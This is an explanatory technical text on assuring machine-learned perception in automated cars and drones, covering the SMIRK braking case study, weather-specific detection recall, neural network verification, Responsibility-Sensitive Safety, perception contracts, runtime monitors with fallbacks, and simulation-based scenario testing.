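In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator, and published the code, data and safety case. Radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones. The operational design domain is deliberately easy, limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

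The simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the camera network on three adults and used two more for internal tests. They kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification, so the final test used figures that were new to the network. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran it on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Camera network alone | With anomaly detector |
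|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met all its requirements, but that conclusion depends on which limit applies in the last row. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while their results use a limit of 3%. Under the written limit, neither version meets every requirement, because the camera network alone raises too many false alarms and adding the anomaly detector causes too many repeated misses.

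Most of the extra misses were of one figure, the male construction worker. When the anomaly detector, which is meant to protect against unfamiliar objects, was switched on, misses of the man rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The training data contained no construction workers, so his clothing probably looked anomalous. The system also continues to reject any object it has rejected once, so a single error causes a long run of misses. Average precision within 80 metres fell only from 0.9945 to 0.988, even though total misses rose from 210 to 2,972.

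Misses in the SMIRK data also cluster strongly. Without the anomaly detector, the network missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of frames. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times higher, even in a simulator with perfect weather.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame every time but still hit two of them, who had started only 15 and 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop. A system can therefore score perfectly on detection and still hit someone. Borg and colleagues took the main accuracy target, 93% within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a crash limit, and then checked that it worked in their simulator. ISCaP could supply the missing link between the accuracy target and a crash limit.

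*Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving* (Kochanthara and colleagues, 2024) assesses the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, for use on a Dutch motorway. It identifies 58 safety requirements, of which the software's design met 38. The design met all the requirements for conventional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning. Because the assessment covered the design, the software could still fail a test of a requirement that the design met, and another part of a finished car might compensate for a requirement that the design did not meet.

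Such an assessment also goes out of date quickly. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) counts 11 versions of Apollo since 2017. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers, mostly from the automotive industry, who described networks and sensors changing faster than the documents that specify them. After a camera upgrade or a retraining, a team may be testing against requirements written for an earlier system. Interviews cannot measure how often this happens, but they suggest that a test report should always identify the versions of the software, sensors and requirements it covers.

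### Fog, rain and the danger of a single average

A detector's average score across all weather can hide a failure in one kind of weather. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a recent object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images, and sorted its results by weather and time of day. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of the labelled people.

| Situation | People found | People labelled | Recall |
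|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 22.7% |

The labels include small, distant figures, and a moving car sees each person many times, so a car would not necessarily miss a third of the pedestrians in its path. The comparison between conditions is more informative. For fog at dawn or dusk, an exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, entirely below the overall figure. The weakness therefore looks real, although detections of people in the same image are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

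CUBICS estimates recall separately for each situation, updates each estimate as evidence arrives, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. For people, the overall recall is the same as with simple pooling, but the uncertainty is about 21 times as large because pooling doesn't account for how little evidence there is for some situations. With very little data, an estimate stays close to its starting assumption. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. CUBICS estimated the detector's recall in that situation at 33% with high uncertainty, while a simple count would give zero. An engineer could respond by collecting more foggy images or by excluding fog from the operational design domain.

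CUBICS depends on knowing the conditions in which each image was taken. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved, although the detector had not changed. The mislabelling had the most effect where there was little correctly labelled data. CUBICS also treats detections within each situation as independent, so it does not solve the problem of runs of misses.

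### Deliberate interference with sensors

Deliberate attacks, as well as weather, can cause perception errors. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports that a research network misread a physically altered stop sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) later tested commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than research on academic networks had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after recognising it, so briefly hiding it has little effect.

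That memory is a useful defence, and so is comparing the camera's output with radar, lidar and a stored map. Checks on whether objects move plausibly can also expose false positions. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) reports an experiment with randomly injected errors, in which such checks caught more than 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres. The checks grew less effective as the errors lasted longer, which is a serious limitation against an attacker who can sustain the interference. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor measure of resistance to attack, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that a random sample leaves out.

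### How far a position estimate can be wrong

Localisation has a simpler measure of success, the distance between the estimated and true positions, but the average distance can mislead in the same way. A car 2.0 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.75 metres on each side. If steering may drift by 0.25 metres and the map may be wrong by 0.10 metres, that leaves 0.40 metres for localisation error.

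A car's alert limit is the largest position error it can tolerate. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid et al., 2019) uses American road geometry to derive sideways limits of 0.57 metres on motorways and 0.29 metres on local streets. The typical error must be much smaller for the car to stay within these limits almost always, so the paper calls for accuracy of 0.20 metres on motorways and 0.10 metres on local streets, 95% of the time.

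A car in service cannot measure its true position error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. The car can continue while the protection level is below the alert limit. If the level rises above the limit, perhaps because tall buildings block satellite signals, the car must slow down, use another source of position or seek a minimal risk condition. It is dangerous for the error to exceed the alert limit while the protection level remains below it, because the car then has no warning. Integrity is the ability to avoid this case.

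Aviation developed these ideas for satellite navigation, where a receiver can compare signals from different satellites and exclude one that is inconsistent with the others. The calculations use a list of known faults and estimates of how often each occurs. Learned map matching has no equivalent list. A network compares the current lidar or camera view with a stored map, scores many possible positions and picks the best. Training can teach it to rely on kerbs and buildings and ignore parked cars. But in a tunnel with identical pillars, two positions may score almost equally well, and after roadworks the highest-scoring position may be wrong.

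Suppose one match in 10,000 places the car a full lane, 3.5 metres, to one side. This adds only about a third of a millimetre to the average error, so the average would not reveal it. Testers need to compare the estimates with a more accurate reference and count how often the error exceeds the protection level, separately for tunnels, open roads and dense streets. By the zero-failure formula, showing that this happens less than once in 10 million estimates takes 30 million independent estimates without a failure. That requires much more than the 833 hours of driving it takes to collect 30 million estimates at ten a second, because consecutive estimates on the same street share the same buildings and the same mistakes, so they are not independent.

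Developers can reduce the testing burden by comparing the position estimate from map matching with estimates from wheel sensors, motion sensors and satellites. A large error then goes unnoticed only if the sources' errors are consistent with each other. The same comparison helps protect against false satellite signals, which can otherwise shift the estimated position without an obvious loss of reception.

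### Drones without satellite positioning

A drone that loses satellite positioning can estimate its position by combining motion sensor readings with images of the ground from a downward-facing camera. Small errors accumulate with distance. If they amount to 1% of the distance flown, the drone will be 50 metres off after 5 kilometres, which is enough to deliver a package to the wrong garden.

The drone can correct this drift by matching its camera view to stored satellite or aerial images. A learned matcher can handle some changes in light and season, but it finds few distinctive features over water, unbroken forest or fresh snow, and old images may show buildings that no longer exist. The protection level should grow with the distance flown since the last successful match. With the same 1% drift, a match every 500 metres would keep the accumulated error to about 5 metres, plus the error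 of the match itself.

The acceptable position error depends on the stage of flight. Satellite-guided airliner approaches down to 200 feet use alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. Similar limits might suit a small drone cruising over open country, but not one lowering a parcel between a tree and a washing line. For the delivery, the drone needs sensors that observe the delivery point directly, and the evidence for those sensors has to cover detecting wires and people and working in poor light, as well as measuring position.

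There is much less public evidence for drones than for cars, and developers have less guidance on what to collect. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reports that the aviation guidelines it reviewed give no examples of turning system safety objectives into performance requirements for a component, and do not apply to learned components. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since proposed rules for learned components. Meanwhile, a drone developer could adapt the ISCaP calculation by replacing the stopped car with an approaching helicopter or a wire, and counting how many consecutive frames the detector can miss before the drone can no longer avoid the obstacle.

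## Mathematical proofs, runtime monitors and fallback manoeuvres

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas a test on data covers only the inputs in the dataset. However, a proof holds only while its assumptions are true. In driverless vehicles and drones, the assumption most likely to fail is that the software perceives its surroundings correctly. Engineers therefore also use monitors that check the system while it operates, with a simpler backup ready to take over.

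### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses an intruding aircraft's position, heading and speed to select one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers found that 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. However, a network can behave unexpectedly on inputs that fall between those tested.

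*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked these networks against ten properties. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed. Earlier testing had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, only a sample of the possible situations. Reluplex covered every combination of values in the ranges and proved that property for 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing.

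Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If each ReLU is fixed in one of these two modes, the network reduces to linear equations, and linear programming can determine whether any input violates the property. Checking every combination of modes separately would involve up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex starts from a trial solution in which some ReLUs' outputs don't match their inputs, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only for a ReLU that keeps needing repair. If no case contains a violating input, the property holds.

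The method was slow even for networks this small. Checking one property took four and a half days for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Another check found an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers said retraining would address it. The successful proofs covered only the advisories, not whether an aircraft following them would avoid a collision. That also depends on how both aircraft move, which the researchers left for later work.

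### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of the 2026 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, took only about two seconds on many of the problems.

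Image networks are harder to verify, although their size alone no longer prevents it. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Results for perception depend heavily on the network and on how much the image may vary.

| Problem set | What the verifier had to show | Best result |
|---|---|---|
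| Cut-down YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | The detector still finds the object after any small change to the image | 66 of 72 proved |
| Indoor object classifier | The label stays the same after a tiny camera movement | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | The label stays the same after a small change to the pixels | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |

The camera movements in the second row are about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and recording ten frames a second moves 2 metres between frames, about 200,000 times as far.

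Some safety properties also can't be specified precisely, and faster verifiers won't change that. ACAS Xu takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so an engineer can define "intruder directly ahead" exactly. A camera network takes pixels, and nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Most proofs about image networks therefore cover only small changes to particular images, and a proof for one photograph of a pedestrian gives no guarantee about a different pedestrian.

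One way to address this is to connect the perception network to a second network that generates images. In one problem set, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four more numbers control the surroundings. The verifier then checks that the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one. Two tools settled 20 of these 21 problems, proving 8 and disproving 12. In a similar set, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, several tools settled all 60. This approach gives the inputs a physical meaning, but the proof covers only images the generator can draw.

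Verifiers can be wrong. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and had one incorrect result, while another tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also lead to conflicting results. In a set of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 properties and two other tools for disproving 17, so at least one property was both proved and disproved. The rules allow this when a counterexample lies within a small rounding tolerance. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Ladner and colleagues want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that another program can check, which would be very important to anyone relying on a verifier in a safety case.

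### A following distance with a proof

Proofs about driving decisions are easier than proofs about perception, because distance, speed and braking follow simple equations. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor.

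The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v𝒻² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it then guarantees, and B is the hardest braking by the front car.

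Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 36.75 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

The proof first covers a single episode of braking. Because the rear car brakes more gently, the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped, so a gap that is large enough at both moments is large enough throughout. The proof then covers repeated braking. A car that starts at a safe distance must brake whenever the gap becomes too small, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula rules out a collision during each episode, and therefore during any number of them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of this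 proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, with a way to turn the verified model into code that keeps the guarantee.

A safety filter checks each action a planner proposes against such a rule and changes any that would break it. RSS suits this use because it gives one upper limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby car, and the filter can apply the lowest. The planner can then be a learned component that nobody has verified.

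The guarantee depends on the values assumed for braking and response time. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs a gap of 29 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 47 metres. Always planning for that case would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which would be impractical in traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Raising the response time in the example from 0.5 to 1 second increases the gap from 22 to 36 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run outside the vehicle, where communication can add delay.

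RSS also aims to prevent only the crashes that the automated car causes. When a car has traffic on every side, no rule about its own behaviour can stop another driver from steering into it.

### When perception overstates the gap

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the formula uses the true gap, and the car has only an estimate. Suppose perception reports 22 metres when the true gap is 19. The safety filter accepts the gap, and the front car then brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car is 3 metres short of the distance it needs and hits the front car at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

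An error in speed has a similar effect. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but perception reports 20, the filter calculates a required gap of 22 metres when the correct figure is almost 27. If perception misses the front car, the filter has no gap to check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors in a separate argument that relies on redundant sensing systems failing independently. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic works if the systems are independent. Two systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and the zero-failure formula requires about 95,000 hours of data to support each system's rate. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other system, the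 joint rate rises to one in about 3 million hours, more than 300 times the target.

### Perception contracts

Another approach is to include the perception error in the proof. If the perception system never overestimates the gap by more than 2 metres, a car that keeps a reported gap of at least 24 metres always has a true gap of at least 22 metres.

A perception contract generalises this. For each true state of the vehicle, it specifies a set of outputs that perception may produce. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real perception software stays within the set in every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for any output in the set. Engineers can often prove correctness because they know the equations of the vehicle and the controller, but they usually have to estimate conformance from data. Researchers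 have used such contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and vision-based formation flight.

A vehicle in service has access to its software's output but not to its true state, so it cannot look up the contract directly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the contract. Its method estimates the set of true states that could have produced each perception output, selects the riskiest, and controls the car as if it were in that state.

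To build the reversed contract, the researchers collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs over three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings. They used these to train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of possible answers instead of one. They then tested a simulated car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. The car used the YOLO detector to find vehicles and the LaneNet network to find lanes. The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers.

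With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the real perception software, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average.

| Steering controller | Unsafe before correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
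| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the perception software must conform to the contract, and an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in any less risky one. They traced all 12 remaining failures to violations of the second assumption. On test data, the estimated set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, so a system making ten independent estimates a second would miss it almost once a second.

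The assumption about risk is reasonable for following distance but less convincing for steering. Braking hard enough to avoid a near vehicle is also hard enough to avoid a more distant one. But if the car might be near either edge of its lane, a sharp turn away from the left edge could take it over the right one. The experiment is good evidence that allowing for perception error can prevent crashes in simulated fog and rain, but the proof does not yet apply to the system the researchers tested.

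### Who checks the bound in untested conditions?

A contract covers only the environments its developers included, and Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the factors that matter. In service, the car cannot check whether its state estimate meets the contract, because that would require knowing the true state. Engineers can compare recordings with a more accurate reference, but only after the car has acted on the estimate.

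Statistical methods give the bound better support from data but don't remove this limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines bounds on perception error with a calculation of every state the vehicle could reach over a set period. Conformal prediction measures errors on a calibration dataset and sets the bound so that, for instance, 95% of new errors should fall inside it. The bounds can vary with the state, so they can be wider where perception is worse. The 95% applies only if the new conditions resemble the calibration data, so a bound calibrated on clear days gives no assurance in fog.

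*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes a related approach to missed detections. Its safety filter has the robot collect more observations as it moves, which increases the expected distance to the nearest undetected hazard. This helps only if later observations don't repeat earlier mistakes, but real detectors often miss the same object many times in a row. The method also excludes extreme cases before setting its margin, so its guarantee reflects typical performance. This is a sensible way to make a robot usable, but extreme cases matter most in a robotaxi's safety case.

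Treating a bound as simply met or broken can also be wasteful. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* keeps detection distance as a continuous quantity, because a late detection may still let the car brake enough to avoid a crash or reduce its severity.

No one can verify the bound for untested conditions. A developer has to keep the vehicle out of those conditions through its operational design domain or give it a way to recognise them and respond safely, and both options require a monitor.

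### A monitor, a switch and a simpler backup

Runtime assurance is the usual arrangement for such a monitor. The standards body ASTM describes it for unmanned aircraft in F3269, whose current version dates from 2021. An untrusted "complex function", which may be a learned component, normally controls the aircraft. According to ASTM, a safety monitor watches the function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. The standard's worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground (ASTM, 2021).

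That ground-avoidance system is already in service on military aircraft. According to Brat and Pai's NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), the system warns the pilot of an imminent impact and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. At NASA's Ames Research Center, He and Schumann have combined runtime monitoring with a camera-based network that steers an unmanned aircraft along the centre of a runway.

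The arrangement is attractive because engineers need to understand only the simpler parts thoroughly and can work out when the monitor must act without analysing the network that flies the drone. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 m/s. Its backup controller can slow it at 3 m/s², so it needs 37.5 metres to stop, plus 7.5 metres if the switch takes half a second. The monitor must therefore act at least 45 metres from the edge, or 50 metres if the position estimate may be wrong by 5 metres.

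Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. This is true only if the monitor detects every dangerous surprise in time and the backup can deal with it. Brat and Pai are more cautious. They recommend assuring the monitor to a level that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and verifying the backup from every state in which it might have to take over. They also insist that runtime assurance does not replace assuring the underlying function.

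### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Monitoring the drone's distance from a boundary is easy because the distance is a single number. Recognising that a camera image is unlike the training data is much harder. Typical detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, or how much several networks disagree about the image, and raise an alarm when the result exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

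False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the detector looks accurate. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

The rate of missed alarms is also difficult to measure. Testers can try snow, costumes and overturned lorries, but the result applies only to the examples they thought of, and the detector is meant to catch the ones they didn't. The network can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and make an error on a familiar-looking one.

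How a vehicle responds to an alarm matters as much as detecting the problem. The SMIRK experiment showed that ignoring every object that an anomaly detector rejects can make a car miss more pedestrians. Treating an unfamiliar object as a possible obstacle would be safer for pedestrians but would cause more unnecessary braking.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor adds little if it fails for the same reason as the system it checks. If a planner and its safety filter both use the same list of detected objects, neither can account for a pedestrian missing from that list. The filter will then allow the planner to keep driving, even if the filter's logic has been fully proved correct. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor be as independent as possible from the main function, and that it not be disabled by conditions that make the main function fail.

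*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models this dependence at junctions. In some of its experiments, the driving policy, including its safety monitors, fails with a probability of one in a thousand when perception fails and one in a million when perception works. Perception failures had little effect on the overall risk because they were rare in the model and the policy usually still worked when they occurred.

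That finding depends heavily on the 0.001 probability that the monitor fails when perception does. If perception fails in one hazard in 100,000, the combined failure contributes one crash in 100 million hazards, well below the one in a million from other causes. But if the monitor uses the same faulty object list, it might fail almost every time perception does, and the contribution would then be about one in 100,000, ten times the risk from everything else. Before accepting a low figure for this probability, an assessor should ask what information the monitor has that the main system lacks.

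A radar that checks for anything solid in the car's path, without classifying it, could provide such information. Its simplicity makes it easier to verify and less likely to share a camera network's errors, but it may also trigger braking for a harmless metal plate. More independent monitors often raise more false alarms because they are simpler and have less information about the scene.

### When stopping or landing is dangerous

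Every alarm leads to a fallback, usually an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. For a car, this means a stable stop, but whether the stop is safe depends on the place. Stopping in a quiet street may be nearly harmless, while on a railway crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel, driving another 50 metres could be far safer. Stopped cars can also block junctions, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

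On a motorway, the main danger to a stopped robotaxi is being hit from behind. A driver at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If the robotaxi has stopped just round a bend and the driver can see only 80 metres ahead, braking alone will not prevent a crash. The driver may be legally at fault for going too fast, but the robotaxi's passengers are still in danger.

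False alarms make this worse. With the detector described above, about one alarm in 106 is real. If driving on through an unfamiliar scene causes a crash once in 100 times, ignoring alarms causes about one crash per 10,600 alarms. Stopping in a live lane is worthwhile only if it is safer than that. Slowing down or continuing to the next lay-by may be a better response if the car can still perceive enough to do so.

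A drone can hover only while its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing drone normally cannot hover. Landing immediately may bring the drone down on a road or a crowd. A parachute reduces the force of the impact but leaves its location uncertain. A drone that descends 60 metres at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind drifts almost 100 metres. Returning to base avoids these problems but requires power and a working position estimate, either of which may have failed.

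Brat and Pai recommend verifying the backup from every possible state, which is demanding. In practice, a drone needs several fallbacks and a rule for choosing among them. It also needs landing sites it can reach from any point on the route with its remaining power. Each fallback has its own operating limits. A car that pulls over when its cameras fail in heavy snow still has to find the edge of the road, and a drone that lands after losing satellite positioning still has to find clear ground.

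## Simulation and test-track experiments

In simulation or on a closed track, engineers can repeat a dangerous event, change one detail, and test every new software release against it. The value of the results depends on which events they choose and how closely the simulator matches the road.

### How engineers build a scenario test

A scenario is a short sequence of events to which the tested vehicle must respond. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a large programme of scenario tests in which another road user starts a conflict and Waymo's car must brake or steer urgently to avoid a collision. Waymo tests for sensor failures and other faults separately.

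Waymo's engineers begin by systematically listing combinations of road user, road layout and manoeuvre. They remove those that cannot occur in the operational design domain or cannot lead to a conflict, then check the list against American crash databases. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers take speeds and accelerations from recordings of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes and from Waymo's own vehicles. Before Waymo expanded from suburban Chandler, Arizona, its recordings showed large groups of pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path.

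Engineers then turn each description into a set of concrete tests. For example, "A vehicle pulls out of a driveway" becomes versions with different speeds, accelerations and times to collision, with or without parked cars blocking the view. Engineers cannot test every combination, because ten values for each of six parameters would make a million versions of one scenario. Waymo samples representative versions and concentrates on those in which a quick driver would avoid a collision and a slow one would not, because a test that every driver passes, or every driver fails, cannot distinguish good software from bad.

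Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver in the same scenarios. To pass, the software must have no more collisions than the model and no more events with a high risk of serious injury. Requiring zero collisions would be too strict, because some conflicts leave no time to stop. The software must pass in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, so good results with turning cars cannot make up for bad ones with cyclists.

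The software met this standard across more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result is not a crash rate. Comparing releases also takes judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it braked hard where the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo considered the braking more cautious and made no changes, since the new release still met the standard.

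### Replayed recordings and traffic that reacts

In a plain replay of a recorded drive, every other road user follows its recorded path whatever the tested car does. If the original car kept its speed and the new software brakes, the recorded car behind does not slow down, so the simulation shows a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Replay can also hide danger. If a recorded cyclist swerved to avoid the original car, the cyclist will swerve again even if the new software gives no warning of what the car is about to do.

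In closed-loop simulation, a behaviour model chooses each road user's next move from the current positions and speeds. This removes the errors of replay, but the behaviour model may be wrong. If simulated drivers always make room for a merging robotaxi, the robotaxi will appear safer than it would be among drivers who don't. Replay is often good enough for an event that leaves the other person no time to react, but merging and other long interactions need traffic that reacts.

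These choices can affect a company's published safety record. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. Of the 47 contacts it counted in 6.1 million miles during 2019, 29 happened only in simulation.

### Importance sampling for rare crashes

Reactive simulation can estimate a crash rate, but most simulated trips, like most real ones, are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulator, then corrects the estimated crash rate for their increased frequency.

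Let x be everything the other road users do during one trip. Its probability is p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the test. After n simulated trips, the estimated crash probability per trip is

(1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where C(xᵢ) is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. A crash in a situation that the test made 1,000 times more common therefore counts as a thousandth of a crash.

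Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of these cut-ins and at no other time. Its crash rate is one in a million trips, so an engineer simulating ordinary traffic would need about 50 million trips to observe 50 crashes. If the engineer puts a dangerous cut-in into half of all trips, 1,000 trips will produce about 50 crashes. The engineer then weights each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million. This estimate is about as precise as the one from ordinary traffic but takes 50,000 times fewer trips.

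The estimate is valid only if the model of ordinary traffic is right. If dangerous cut-ins happen once in 10,000 trips, ten times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. Simulating more trips makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. The simulation must also include every kind of event that could cause a crash. If lorries shed tyres on real roads but never in the simulator, the estimate omits the crashes those tyres cause.

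The estimate becomes erratic if the test concentrates on the wrong dangers. Suppose the car in the example also crashes once on a trip without a cut-in. Such trips are twice as common in ordinary traffic as in the test, so this crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate from one in a million to about one in 500.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Engineers cannot work out by hand which manoeuvres to make more common in a simulation of a long drive among many vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to determine when a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous, and with what probability. The rest of the time, the vehicles drove as they would in ordinary traffic.

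The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for useful outcomes gradually change its behaviour. This normally fails for rare crashes because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing useful to learn from. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one experiment made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joined the remaining ones together.

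The table gives the number of trips needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
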